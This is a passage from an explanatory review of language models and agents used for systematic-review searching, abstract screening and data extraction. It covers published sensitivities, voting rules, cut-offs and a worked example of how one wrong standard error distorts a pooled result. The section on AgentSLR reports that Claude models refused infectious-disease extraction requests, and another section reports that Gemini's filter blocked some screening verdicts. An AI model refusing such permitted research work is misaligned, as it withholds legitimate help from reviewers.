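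Across 86 questions, the agent scored 0.69 on a 0-to-1 scale, where scores are higher when the most relevant documents are in the top ten. A conventional keyword search scored 0.46, and the best system from the same research group scored 0.82. The agent also found 438 highly relevant documents that were missing from the reference list. Its score was only 0.53 before GPT-4o graded the missing documents, another case in which an incomplete reference standard lowered the score for correct answers. However, the test used general web text, and finding ten relevant documents is much easier than finding every eligible trial.

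Several commercial tools search the academic literature in a similar way. According to a list from the EPPI Centre, a British research group that develops review methods, Undermind reads hundreds to thousands of papers per request and follows citations from one paper to the next. Elicit searches an index of about 138 million papers and 500,000 clinical trials. Many products sold as agents have followed a fixed sequence of steps, but Tay's *From Fixed Search Workflows to Agentic Academic Search* describes a possible shift towards systems in which the model picks its own tools.

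In tests of literature searching, language models have missed too many studies for reviewers who need every one. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, asked seven agents to find the laboratory papers behind a 2006 review of how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. They ran each agent five times. Claude Opus 4.8 did best but missed about half of the papers. Its runs found from 37% to 74%, so a reviewer who ran it once could get half as many papers as a colleague who made the same request. GPT-5.5 found 38.9%, and runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro found from 5% to 37%. Romanov and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Clark and others, in which searches by language models missed 68% to 96% of the relevant studies.

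The figures are no better in *TaxoBench* (2026), which tested agents against the papers that experts had cited. The best of seven agents, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them. A re-test with three newer agents reached at most 25%, and these agents gained sensitivity mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. Both tests understate how well agents find relevant papers, because experts who write an overview select papers partly by taste, and an agent gets no credit for a relevant paper they left out. Even so, the agents miss far too many papers for their lists to replace a database search. A list can still supplement a search by adding eligible studies that the search missed.

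Invented references have become less of a problem. Five of Romanov's seven agents produced none. In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, Tay considers the problem largely solved in academic tools, where it is now harder to make the text faithful to the papers it cites. A reviewer can detect an invented paper by looking it up, but has no similar way to detect a paper the agent missed. A published Boolean query at least lets other people rerun the search, though Hamilton's team found that they often get a different number of records.

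Agents also lose papers to paywalls, because without a library's subscriptions they can often read only the abstract, which may not mention the relevant outcome. Human teams have the same difficulty. Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) gathered the records of five reviews at a Thai university for *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* and had to drop those whose full text was missing or inaccessible. The losses ranged from 24 of 3,966 records (0.6%) to 115 of 485 (24%), and one of the lost studies was eligible. Paywalls probably don't account for all of the losses. The team dropped the records before testing any models, so the models' scores don't reflect the losses.

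### What goes into a screening prompt

Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, wrote a screening prompt for a living systematic review, one that its team updates as new studies appear. The review covers drugs that act on dopamine as a treatment for anhedonia (loss of pleasure) in people with depression. The team turned the review's PICO into eight true/false items for GPT-4o, most of them worded as reasons to exclude a study. For example, one item tells the model to return TRUE if the abstract does not report a study among people with depression.

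Homiar's team spent an estimated 30 to 40 hours between July and September 2024 revising the prompt on 1,045 records that people had already screened. They kept these records out of the final test. Direct instructions and specific terms made the model's answers more stable, so the team named two older antidepressants in the final prompt and specified that chronic depression counts as depression. In one intermediate version, as published, the model was supposed to return TRUE for the item "not_rct" if the study was a randomised trial, the opposite of what the name implies. Testing a prompt on labelled records is a good way to catch such mistakes.

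Looareesuwan's team built up their prompt in stages, which show what each part is meant to do:

- The first version gave the model the role of an assistant reviewer, the PICO plus the eligible study designs, the record, and a required answer of eligible or ineligible with a reason.
- In the second version, the model checked one criterion at a time and stopped at the first that failed.
- The third version made it write down what the abstract reports about each criterion, and whether that matches, before it gave a verdict.
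- For the last version, the review's experts adjusted the descriptions of the criteria, aiming for 100% sensitivity whatever the cost in extra reading.

In the third version, the model must also assume that the full text might meet any criterion the abstract does not mention. It may reject a record only if the abstract clearly contradicts a criterion. For full texts, the team reversed the rule and made missing information grounds for exclusion. They developed all this on five example studies per review, too few to tell which of the changes helped.

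A structured answer makes the model's decisions easier to check. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026) had two Llama models screen records for a review. The models stated whether each record met each of three criteria, with supporting evidence from the abstract, then gave a verdict and a confidence score from 0 to 100. People rechecked any record that scored below 80. The model generates this score as part of its answer, so a score of 90 does not mean that nine in ten such verdicts are right.

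### Studies missed and reading saved

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 40 are eligible, and a model screens them with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. It finds 38 of the eligible studies and misses two. It also keeps 10% of the 9,960 ineligible records, or 996, so people have 1,034 records left to read. The table compares this with a more lenient and a stricter model:

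| Sensitivity | Specificity | Eligible studies missed | Records left to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 80% | 1 | 2,031 |
| 95% | 90% | 2 | 1,034 |
| 90% | 95% | 4 | 534 |

Homiar and colleagues cite estimates of two to five minutes to screen a record. At that speed, the model in the middle row would save one reader between 300 and 750 hours. Moving to the bottom row would spare the reader another 500 records, or 17 to 42 hours, but would mean missing two more studies. Whether missing them is acceptable depends on which studies they are.

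Real tests include few eligible studies, so even a perfect result leaves a lot of uncertainty about a model's true miss rate. If that rate is m, the chance that the model finds all 40 of 40 studies is (1 − m)⁴⁰. This chance is 5% when m is 0.072, so a model that misses about 7% of eligible studies in the long run could still get a perfect score. By the same calculation, finding 18 of 18 is compatible with a miss rate of 15%, and finding 60 of 60 with one of 5%.

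### Relevance scores and cut-offs

The model can give each record a relevance score instead of a yes or no, as the models in LUMEN do, and the team then chooses a cut-off. In *SESR-Eval* (2025), a test on software engineering reviews, moving the cut-off from one end of the rating scale to the other lowered sensitivity from 1.00 to 0.23 and raised precision from 0.12 to 0.50.

The best cut-off is hard to know in advance. Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, had three small models rate the records of three published reviews from 0 to 100. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 65 in a review of vaccine literacy, 97 in one of antibiotic-resistant bacteria and 55 in one of vitamins for COVID-19. This model gave almost every record in the bacteria review a high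 score. Whether the cut-off was 25, 50 or 75, it kept 99.7% of the records that people had passed, but also about 87% of those they had rejected. For Gemma 2 9B, the best cut-offs in the same three reviews were 75, 55 and 35.

Sciurti's team could calculate these values because they already had the human decisions. In a new review, reviewers would have to label a sample first, and a random sample of 500 records from the example above would contain only about two eligible studies. Homiar's team dealt with this by deliberately including records that had passed human screening in their first batch, which is possible only after some screening has been done.

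### Several models voting

When several models screen the same records, the result depends heavily on how the team combines their votes. Suppose that three models each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% and that their mistakes are unrelated. For the same 10,000 records, the expected results are:

| Rule for keeping a record | Eligible studies missed | Records left to read |
|---|---|---|
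| One model alone | 4 | 1,032 |
| At least one of three votes to keep it | fewer than 0.1 | 2,739 |
| At least two of three | about 1 | 318 |
| All three | about 11 | 39 |

Majority voting looks like the best compromise because it improves on a single model in both columns. The actual gain is smaller than the table shows, since models tend to make mistakes on the same records.

Voting still worked well for Sciurti and colleagues. A majority vote of the three small models kept every study finally included in their three reviews (18, 25 and 37 studies), even at a cut-off of 75, with specificities between 86.5% and 96.1%. OpenAI charged between $0.14 and $1.93 per review for GPT-4o mini, the one commercial model.

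Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, accept an automatic verdict only if three models agree, and people decide the rest. This is as safe as the "at least one" rule in the table, because a record is excluded without human review only when all three models reject it. The team used GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all since superseded. The models agreed on about four in five of 2,499 records. Among 1,647 records on which the models agreed, and which the team had not used to develop the prompt, the models rejected one of the 187 that a human reader would have kept.

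They report that full agreement beat majority voting on every measure in six datasets. But the comparison favours their method, because they scored full agreement only on records where the models agreed, which are likely to be easier, and scored majority voting on all records. The stated saving of over 70% of human decisions is also too high, because it assumes that two people screened the 471 records used for calibration. Three people did, which lowers the saving to about 62%.

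As a sensible safeguard, the team compares the models' decisions with the human ones on the calibration records before relying on the models, and returns to manual screening if agreement is too low. Hilkenmeier's suggested thresholds include an F1 of 0.9, which one of the six datasets would have failed with an F1 of 0.78. But in that dataset, the models missed no eligible studies among the records they agreed on. The F1 was low because they kept ineligible records, so a rule based on sensitivity would have let the team continue.

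Gemini also returned no verdict on 15 records, apparently because words such as "incest" triggered its content filter. A team reviewing research on child abuse could lose many records this way unless someone checks for missing answers.

### A model as second or third reviewer

A more cautious approach is to have a person read every record and replace only the second reader with a model. A record is then excluded only if both reject it. If the person misses 13.4% of eligible studies (the average in Gartlehner's trial of volunteer screeners), the model misses 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will miss 0.7%. Replacing the second reader halves the human reading, while letting the model in the worked example screen alone cuts it by about 90%.

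A model used as a third reviewer alongside two people saves them no reading and can only catch their mistakes. Vivekanantha and colleagues tested GPT-5 in this role between September and November 2025, on 251 full texts from their three orthopaedic reviews. Two people screened the same articles, and a senior colleague settled every disagreement between them or with the model. GPT-5 correctly included 37 of the 39 eligible studies, a sensitivity of 100% in one review and 93.3% in each of the others. Its decisions matched the senior colleague's on all seven articles the two people had disagreed about, and it correctly excluded three studies they had included. For the largest review, the model's screening took 58 minutes and cost $3.29.

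These figures probably overstate the model's performance. GPT-5 had also screened the abstracts, so the 251 articles left out any eligible study it had rejected at that stage. In the shoulder review, it had reduced 2,747 records to 35. The senior colleague checked only disagreements, so shared mistakes counted as correct. Each of the two larger reviews had only 15 eligible studies, so the 95% confidence interval around 93.3% runs from 68.1% to 99.8%.

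GPT-5's stated reason for one of its two wrong exclusions was that nothing in the article confirmed the age group, treatments, outcomes or study design. An article on children's elbow fractures is unlikely to omit all of these, so the program that extracted the text from the PDF may have failed. If so, checking for unusually short extracted texts would catch this kind of error.

### Active learning and when to stop

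A reviewer who uses active learning needs a rule for when to stop reading. A simple one is to quit after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row, say 200. This saves a lot of reading if the ranking is good, but an eligible study with unusual vocabulary may be much further down the list.

A random sample of the unread records gives a more reliable check, but it can require much more reading. Suppose the reviewer has read 3,000 of 10,000 records, then samples 500 of the remaining 7,000 and finds nothing eligible. The reviewer can then be 95% confident only that no more than about 40 eligible studies remain. To be equally confident that at most two remain, the reviewer would have to sample about 4,400 records, nearly two-thirds of the unread ones, and find nothing eligible. Teams therefore usually can't have both a short reading list and a firm guarantee, and the same limit applies when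 they sample the records a language model has rejected.

In *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening*, Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues (2026) compared a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, with four older classifiers of the kind that active learning uses. They trained the classifiers on word frequencies in 70% of the records from six medical reviews and on the human decisions about those records. They gave Llama only the eligibility criteria, and tested all five models on the other 30%.

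The human benchmark was a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.79. These figures match Gartlehner's trial of volunteers, so meeting the benchmark does not mean screening as well as an experienced reviewer. On average, Llama matched the benchmark for sensitivity but fell short on specificity. Three of the four classifiers did the reverse. The fourth, naïve Bayes, reached a high sensitivity by keeping most of the records.

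A classifier that needs decisions on 70% of the records saves little work in a new review, but an update already has labels from earlier rounds. Aigner and colleagues recommend classifiers for updates, as long as the question hasn't changed and a missed study would do little harm. Homiar's team, which had more than 1,000 labelled records, also informally tried a classifier. It would have saved about 40% of the screening in their updates, compared with 79% to 86% for GPT-4o.

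### Why results differ between reviews

Published sensitivities for abstract screening range from under 60% to 100%:

| Test | Model | Records (positives) | Positive means | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homiar and colleagues, first search | GPT-4o | 10,788 (60) | finally included | 100% | 88% |
| Same records | GPT-4o | 10,788 (290) | passed at abstract stage | 91% | 89% |
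| Same review, second update | GPT-4o | 325 (12) | passed at abstract stage | 58% | 92% |
| Wang, Qasem and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 150 (80) | passed at abstract stage | 67.5% | 90% |
| Same records | Llama 4 Scout | 150 (80) | passed at abstract stage | 80% | 89% |
| Looareesuwan and colleagues, five reviews | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 365 to 3,937 (18 to 68) | finally included | 90–100% | 80–97% |

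Much of the spread in sensitivity comes from the choice of reference standard. In the second update of the living review, people passed 12 abstracts and GPT-4o rejected five of them, giving a sensitivity of 58%. After reading the full texts, people rejected the same five and included two that GPT-4o had kept, so its sensitivity against the final list is 100%. The final list is the more relevant standard because its studies enter the analysis, but it omits any study that people wrongly rejected at the abstract stage. It is also short. The first update added one study and the second added two, so their perfect scores are weak evidence by themselves, and most of the evidence comes from the 60 studies in the first search.

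The figures for the Llama models come from abstract-stage decisions, so some of the 26 and 16 records they wrongly rejected might have been excluded at full-text review anyway, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap to GPT-4o's 91%. The prompt may also have contributed, because Wang's team counted a record as relevant only if it met all three criteria, whereas Looareesuwan's prompt included an instruction to keep a record when information was missing.

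The sample in the emergency-care test is also puzzling. Wang's team describe its 150 records as a random selection from 1,888, and people judged 53% of the 150 relevant. At that rate, about 1,000 of the 1,888 should have been relevant, yet only 390 went on to full-text review. The sample may not have been random, the people who labelled it may have judged relevance less strictly than those who made the final decisions, or the screening may have missed several hundred relevant records.

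The share of eligible records also affects how much reading a model can save. With the same basic prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed 97% of the records in Looareesuwan's review of hernia repair and 65% in the review of heart-failure costs. Only 0.5% of the hernia records were eligible, compared with 19% of the heart-failure records. Even a perfect model could have removed no more than 81% of the heart-failure records, because the rest were eligible.

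Some topics are harder to screen than others. In Aigner's study, results were better for reviews of pancreatic surgery and animal models of depression than for three older reviews of drug classes. Vague criteria and poorly written abstracts may explain the difference, and some records had a list of authors in place of an abstract. GPT-4o had most trouble with very short abstracts, and Homiar's team suggest leaving abstracts of under 20 words to human reviewers. They had already set aside records with no abstract, which made up 9% of the results of their first search.

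The choice of model also matters, though size is a poor guide to performance. Aigner's Llama, with 8 billion parameters, did about as well on the animal review as one with 70 billion had in an earlier study. In Looareesuwan's test, Qwen 2.5 found 77% to 89% of the eligible studies, while Gemini found 90% to 100%. Llama 3.1 kept a hernia study on rodents on the grounds that it could offer insights relevant to humans. Results varied somewhat between runs of the same model. Over three runs on the full texts of one review, Gemini's sensitivity ranged from 83% to 90%. Homiar's team ran GPT-4o ten times on 73 included studies, and it wrongly rejected a study once in 730 decisions.

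Newer models can still miss eligible records. Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, tested three on 1,000 records from a review of methods for establishing causes of death, 166 of which were eligible at the abstract stage. Without tuning, DeepSeek-V3.2 found 94.0% of the eligible records, and Grok-4.3 and Claude Sonnet-5 each found 92.2%, with specificities of 82% to 86%. A much smaller model that the team had trained on experts' corrections of its reasoning found 96.4%, but its confidence interval overlaps theirs.

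Some of the remaining error may come from the labels. A single expert had screened each record, and when the team compared these decisions with those of a DeepSeek model, 40% of the records needed rechecking. The experts then corrected many labels. The team's small model was closely related to the DeepSeek model that had flagged the records, so the corrected labels may favour it slightly. The team also re-read all the ineligible records that any of the models had kept, and judged about one in five to be borderline cases that a careful reviewer might reasonably have sent to full-text review.

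## Extracting data from trial reports

Reviewers need many facts from the full text of each eligible trial. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,341 data elements in 63 studies from six reviews of treatments, or about 148 per study. The country where a trial took place is easy to find, but the standard deviation of a pain score in one group after 12 weeks takes more work. Cochrane requires double extraction for outcome data and strongly recommends it for study characteristics. Human extractors still make many mistakes, so a model could be useful without being perfect.

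### From the PDF to the table

A PDF records where each character sits on the page, but often not which row or column of a table it belongs to. Many systems therefore start with text recognition. Padarha, Kearns and colleagues built AgentSLR to test language models on reviews of infectious diseases (*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, 2026). AgentSLR turns each page into an image, then uses a text-recognition program to convert the images into Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and table cells with symbols. If a column shifts during conversion, the language model may read a number correctly but assign it to the wrong group.

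Models' accuracy seems to depend somewhat on the format of the papers, although Gulikers (2026) found no statistically significant differences between formats when comparing scores paper by paper. For the thesis *Evaluating LLM-Based Extraction of Meta-Analytic Data from Scientific Papers*, Gulikers gave four models the same 56 papers on learning with social robots as PDFs, as Markdown, and as PDFs with separate images of the tables and figures. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.77 with PDFs and 0.81 with either alternative, and GPT-5.2 improved from 0.70 with PDFs to 0.76 with Markdown.

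The language model then receives the text along with a schema, a fixed list of fields and the entries each one allows. For one group in trial C of the pooling example, part of a completed schema might look like this:

| Field | Permitted entry | Extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Group | painkiller or placebo | painkiller |
| Time point | whole number of weeks | 12 |
| Patients analysed | whole number | 100 |
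| Mean pain score | number | 42 |
| Type of spread | standard deviation, standard error, 95% interval, not stated | standard error |
| Value of spread | positive number | 1.06 |

In AgentSLR, the language model uses tool calls to fill in a form instead of writing free text, and the program rejects any entry that the schema does not allow. The model first flags which kinds of data an article contains, then receives a separate form for each kind. None of its entries broke the schema's rules. By contrast, 23% of the experts' records of mathematical models of Zika transmission contained an invalid entry, and Padarha's team removed these before scoring. A valid entry can still be wrong, because the program would accept 1.06 as either a standard deviation or a standard error.

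A supporting quotation makes each value easier to check. The ReviewPilot system (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) requires the language model to supply a word-for-word excerpt and a page number with every value, and to leave a field empty if the paper neither states nor implies an answer. A program then searches the PDF's text for the excerpts and labels the field "verified" if it finds at least one. The label shows that at least one excerpt is in the paper, but a person still has to judge whether the excerpts support the value.

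### Stated facts and scattered numbers

To extract the country or the drug's name, a model usually needs to find only one sentence. Results are harder because a trial report contains many similar numbers. A trial with three groups, two outcomes and four time points has 24 means and 24 standard deviations, even before any subgroups. A reviewer who wants to compare two groups on one outcome at one time point needs two of each, and they may be in different tables. Some of the numbers may also need converting. If a paper gives only a standard error or a 95% interval for a group's mean, the usual conversions are:

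standard deviation = standard error × √n

standard deviation ≈ √n × (upper limit − lower limit) / 3.92

When a trial reports results by subgroup, the combined mean must be weighted by the number of patients in each subgroup. If 12 boys average 8 points and 18 girls average 10, the combined mean is 9.2, not 9. For one paper in Gulikers's test, the models had to combine the results for boys and girls in this way, and some models failed.

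Models have had trouble extracting numerical results since the earliest tests. *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 was better than smaller open models at extracting yes/no outcomes, such as the number of patients who died, but no model was yet reliable enough for fully automatic meta-analysis.

Language models often leave data out. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini in April 2025 on 58 trials from six published meta-analyses. Sensitivity ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 for basic study information and from 0.21 to 0.76 for statistical results, depending on the model and the prompt. The values the models did extract were mostly right. Missing fields made up 88% of all errors, and wrong values 10%.

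Li's team tried three ways to improve on a general prompt. Asking the model to review its own answers raised sensitivity by 1.8% on average, and merging the answers of the three models raised it by 5.9%. Prompts written for each medical topic, which named the outcomes to look for, raised sensitivity by 14.8% and lowered precision by only 0.8%. Reviewers can easily write such prompts because their protocol already lists the outcomes.

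The results call for some caution, partly because Gemini graded all the answers, including its own. Its grades did match those of human checkers on 96% of a sample of 900. Li's team also state that all the PDFs fitted within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which seems too few for many full trial reports. If the models received only part of the text, they could not have found everything.

In Gulikers's tests, newer models still had trouble choosing the right numbers. The four models had to extract the number of participants and the means and standard deviations from before and after a lesson. The best F1 score was 0.90 for papers that reported their results in text, 0.84 for tables and 0.71 for figures. The gap for figures would have been wider if the same error tolerance had applied to all three, because Gulikers accepted means and standard deviations within 4% of the reference value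 for figures but only within 1% for text and tables.

In 17 papers, the models repeatedly extracted the wrong rows, often too many of them. Gulikers reran these papers, specifying the group, outcome and comparison for every row, and the time point where it mattered. F1 rose from 0.40–0.48 to 0.77–0.89, so the models could read most of the numbers when told which ones the reviewers wanted. Some of the extra rows were probably genuine results that the original reviewers had chosen not to use, so the low first scores were partly due to an unclear request. In a new review, someone would have to identify the right rows in every trial before the model could fill them in, which would use up some of the time saved.

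Gulikers also rechecked a paper whenever several models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference standard, and corrected 14 of the 965 reference values in all.

### How one wrong number changes a pooled result

In the pooling example, trial C found a mean difference of −3 with a standard error of 1.5, so it had only 8% of the weight. Suppose that it had 100 patients in each group and that its results table gave a standard error of 1.06 for each group's mean. The standard deviation, which describes how much patients differ from one another, is then 1.06 × √100, or 10.6. The standard error of the difference between the groups is:

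√(10.6² / 100 + 10.6² / 100) = 1.5

Now suppose that a person or a model enters 1.06 as the standard deviation. The software puts 1.06 in place of 10.6, and the standard error of the difference falls to 0.15. Because the weight depends on the square of the standard error, trial C's weight becomes 100 times as large:

| | Correct entry | Standard error read as standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of trial C | 1.5 | 0.15 |
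| Weights of trials A, B and C | 1, 4 and 0.44 | 1, 4 and 44.4 |
| Trial C's share of the weight | 8% | 90% |
| Pooled effect | −1.35 | −2.82 |
| 95% interval | −2.19 to −0.51 | −3.10 to −2.54 |

The painkiller now seems twice as effective, and the interval is a third as wide and no longer includes the correct estimate, even though every mean in the table is right. A random-effects analysis reduces the error because it weights trials more evenly when their results disagree. With the common DerSimonian–Laird method, the wrong entry gives −2.05 (−3.57 to −0.54), which is still far from the correct estimate.

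The opposite mistake, reading a standard deviation as a standard error, does less harm here. Trial C loses nearly all its weight, and the pooled effect becomes −1.20. Confusing the two therefore matters most when it makes a trial look too precise. The harm grows with the size of the trial, because reading a standard error as a standard deviation multiplies the trial's weight by the number of patients per group.

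A simple plausibility check would catch this error, but a search for the supporting quotation would not, because the number 1.06 does appear in the paper. The wrong entry gives an effect of 2.8 standard deviations, which is enormous for a painkiller, while the correct figure is 0.28. Software could also compare standard deviations across trials that used the same pain scale and flag any that is a tenth the size of the others.

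Figures carry a similar risk because error bars can show standard deviations, standard errors or 95% intervals. Gulikers examined ten papers in which models had extracted wrong standard deviations from figures. Some errors came from converting another measure of spread, and others from reading the wrong figure or choosing the wrong group.

### AgentSLR and the matching of records

Padarha's team tested AgentSLR on reviews by the Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group at Imperial College London. The group is reviewing nine pathogens that the World Health Organization considers likely to cause epidemics. These reviews collect facts about diseases rather than trial results, but the extraction problem is similar because one paper may give several estimates for different ages, places and periods.

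The data include 16,248 records from seven of the reviews, each with the experts' screening decision. These are 27% of the reviews' records, because the team could use only papers with a free full text. One of the models performed about as well on 1,004 paywalled papers, and somewhat better at full-text screening. For extraction, the team used four reviews, on Ebola, Lassa fever, SARS and Zika. The experts' extraction records cover disease parameters (such as the average number of people one case infects), transmission models (equations for how a disease spreads) and outbreaks.

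Scoring such data is difficult because the records have no common labels. If the experts recorded two transmission models from a paper and the language model recorded three, a program must first work out which belong together. Padarha's team calculated a similarity for every possible pair:

s = Σ wₖ × (entries shared in field k / all different entries in field k)

The weights wₖ add up to 1. The paper's worked example has two equally weighted fields, the type of transmission model (SIR or SEIR, two standard kinds) and the measures against the disease.

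| | AI record 1: SIR, vaccination | AI record 2: SIR, treatment | AI record 3: SEIR, quarantine and vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert record A: SIR, vaccination | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Expert record B: SEIR, quarantine and vaccination | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

For example, expert record A and AI record 3 differ in type but share one of two measures, which gives a similarity of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. The program chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity, which here are A with 1 and B with 3. AI record 2 remains unmatched and counts as surplus.

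The team then reported separate scores for whether the language model noticed that a paper contained a kind of data, whether it produced the right number of records, and whether the fields in the matched records were correct. They ran the test in early 2026, with these F1 scores for the fields:

| Model | Parameters | Transmission models | Outbreaks | Average | Cost of one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
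| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.67 | $1,348 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.65 | $277 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.64 | $811 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.64 | $14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.61 | $74 |

Outbreaks have less weight in the average because only two of the reviews had usable outbreak data. The models scored similarly, so a team choosing among them would gain little accuracy by paying more. GPT-5.2 cost 97 times as much as gpt-oss-120b, mainly because it generated far more text while extracting parameters. Across all steps, including screening, Kimi K2.5 had the highest average F1, at 0.74.

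Even the best average, 0.67, covers only matched records, so parameters that the language model missed altogether do not lower it. By count, gpt-oss-120b produced fewer than half as many parameter records as the experts. GPT-5.2 missed fewer, but produced more than twice as many records overall as the experts.

The score also understates accuracy for at least one field, the numerical value of a parameter. gpt-oss-120b had an F1 of only 0.14 to 0.23 for this field, depending on the disease, but six epidemiologists who checked a sample of its output against the papers judged 81% of the values correct. Padarha's team suspect that the scoring program marked equivalent numbers as wrong when their format differed. It may also have mismatched some records, comparing two different estimates from the same paper. The epidemiologists may have been lenient too, because they were checking the model's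 answers rather than extracting the data themselves.

The reviewers still found many errors. Only 40% of the transmission models that gpt-oss-120b flagged were relevant, and it sometimes mistook results cited from earlier work for a paper's own. On a scale from 1 (useless) through 4 (usable with moderate supervision) to 7 (able to work alone), they rated it 4.2 for parameters, 3.9 for outbreaks and 2.8 for transmission models.

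### Screening, speed and refusals in AgentSLR

Padarha's team compared three ways of using gpt-oss-120b to screen papers. When the model screened abstracts and then full texts, recall was 0.81. When it read every full text without screening abstracts first, recall was 0.89, but the cost of text recognition rose from $37 to $303. Recall was highest, at 0.92, when people screened the abstracts and the model screened the full texts. This approach had an advantage because the human decisions came from the same reviews as the reference standard.

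These recall figures appear to be averages of the recall for eligible papers and the recall for ineligible papers, because the published precision, recall and F1 are otherwise inconsistent. If so, they overstate the share of eligible papers the model found. For example, if the model correctly excluded 95% of ineligible papers, an average recall of 0.81 would mean it found only 67% of eligible ones.

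AgentSLR took 20 hours for an average review with 9,132 abstracts, 1,102 full texts and 395 papers for extraction. The team estimated that people would need 385 hours for the same work, about half of it for data extraction. They based this on estimates from one researcher in the review group, such as 30 minutes to extract data from a paper. The 20 hours don't include the time people would need to check the output, which would probably be considerable, judging by the epidemiologists' ratings.

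The team could not include Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because both models refused the requests, as did every other Claude model newer than version 4.0 that they tried. They attribute the refusals to safety filters that react to the vocabulary of infectious diseases. A similar filter blocked only a few of Gemini's verdicts in Hilkenmeier's screening test. Teams reviewing studies of dangerous pathogens should therefore test a model on a few papers before they build a workflow around it. If a model has downloadable weights, as gpt-oss-120b does, a team can also keep using the same version for years, which is useful in a living review.

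### Checkable quotations and extra stages

In October 2026, Xue and colleagues compared ReviewPilot with AgentSLR and with a single prompt on 178 papers from the same pathogen reviews. They used three newer models: gpt-6-luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Besides F1, they calculated a verified-correct rate. A field counted as verified-correct if it matched the reference standard completely and the program found at least one of its supporting quotations in the paper.

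| System | F1, range over three models | Verified-correct rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReviewPilot | 0.777–0.788 | 0.703–0.714 |
| Single prompt | 0.761–0.771 | 0.528–0.561 |
| AgentSLR | 0.735–0.751 | 0.405–0.449 |

ReviewPilot scores only slightly higher than the single prompt on F1, but much higher on the verified-correct rate. Its main benefit may therefore be that reviewers can trace more of the correct answers to a passage in the paper. About 30% of the fields still failed the verified-correct test, because the answer was wrong or incomplete or because the program could not find the quotation.

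The comparison probably favours ReviewPilot. Xue's team had refined its screening procedure and its instructions for writing prompts using scores on the same reviews. They also ran AgentSLR with less reasoning than its developers had used, and counted any paper it rejected in its own screening as having no answers. They ran each system only once per model. The test covered just five fields, all describing transmission models, such as whether the authors had shared their code. None was a numerical result of the kind used in a meta-analysis, so the scores are little evidence about errors like the one in trial C. Nor are they evidence that newer models would do better than the 0.67 in Padarha's test, which covered more fields and used a different scoring method.

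Adding stages to a system does not reliably make it more accurate. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) describes a September 2026 test on 90 papers about intercropping, the practice of growing several crops together. A direct prompt had a higher F1 than two more complex methods for all six models. Part of this lead came from runs in which a method returned no data. On papers where all three methods returned data, the direct prompt was still best for four of the six models. A review team could reasonably start with one clear prompt and add stages only if they improve the results on a few papers whose data people have already extracted.

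### A person checking the model's table

Gartlehner, who also led the trial of volunteer screeners, tested extraction by a model and a person together. The test was a study within reviews, a methods experiment run inside six ongoing reviews. One group of reviewers extracted the data in the usual way. In the other group, Claude extracted the data first and a person checked the results. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced an answer then judged the differences.

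| | Claude and a human checker | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The method with Claude also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or about 20 hours in a review of 30 trials, though Gartlehner and colleagues caution that time was difficult to track consistently. The most common error with both methods was missing data, the same weakness that Li's team found in models working alone. The human checkers evidently missed some of what Claude had left out. Checking an entry against its source is easier than noticing that an entry is missing, so a checker also needs to search the paper for results that are not in the table.

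The small difference in accuracy is less certain than it looks. The published 95% interval for the method with Claude, 90.4% to 91.6%, is what you get if you treat all 9,341 elements as independent. But the elements came from only 63 studies, and one confusing paper can cause many errors, so the true uncertainty is larger. The safer conclusion is that the two methods were about equally accurate and the one with Claude was faster.

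The two methods gave the same answer for 77.2% of the elements, but their error rates of 9% and 11% mean that both were correct for at least 80%. The adjudicators must therefore have accepted two different answers as correct for at least 2.8% of the elements. This fits Carroll's finding that some apparent extraction errors are defensible choices. Counting every mismatch as an error would have made both methods look worse than they were.

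Other published accuracies are in the same range, including 86% for the ISLaR platform in *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* and 93.1% for otto-SR, a system that carries out whole reviews. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the tools, because a tool will score higher on a test with many simple fields than on one made up mostly of outcome data.

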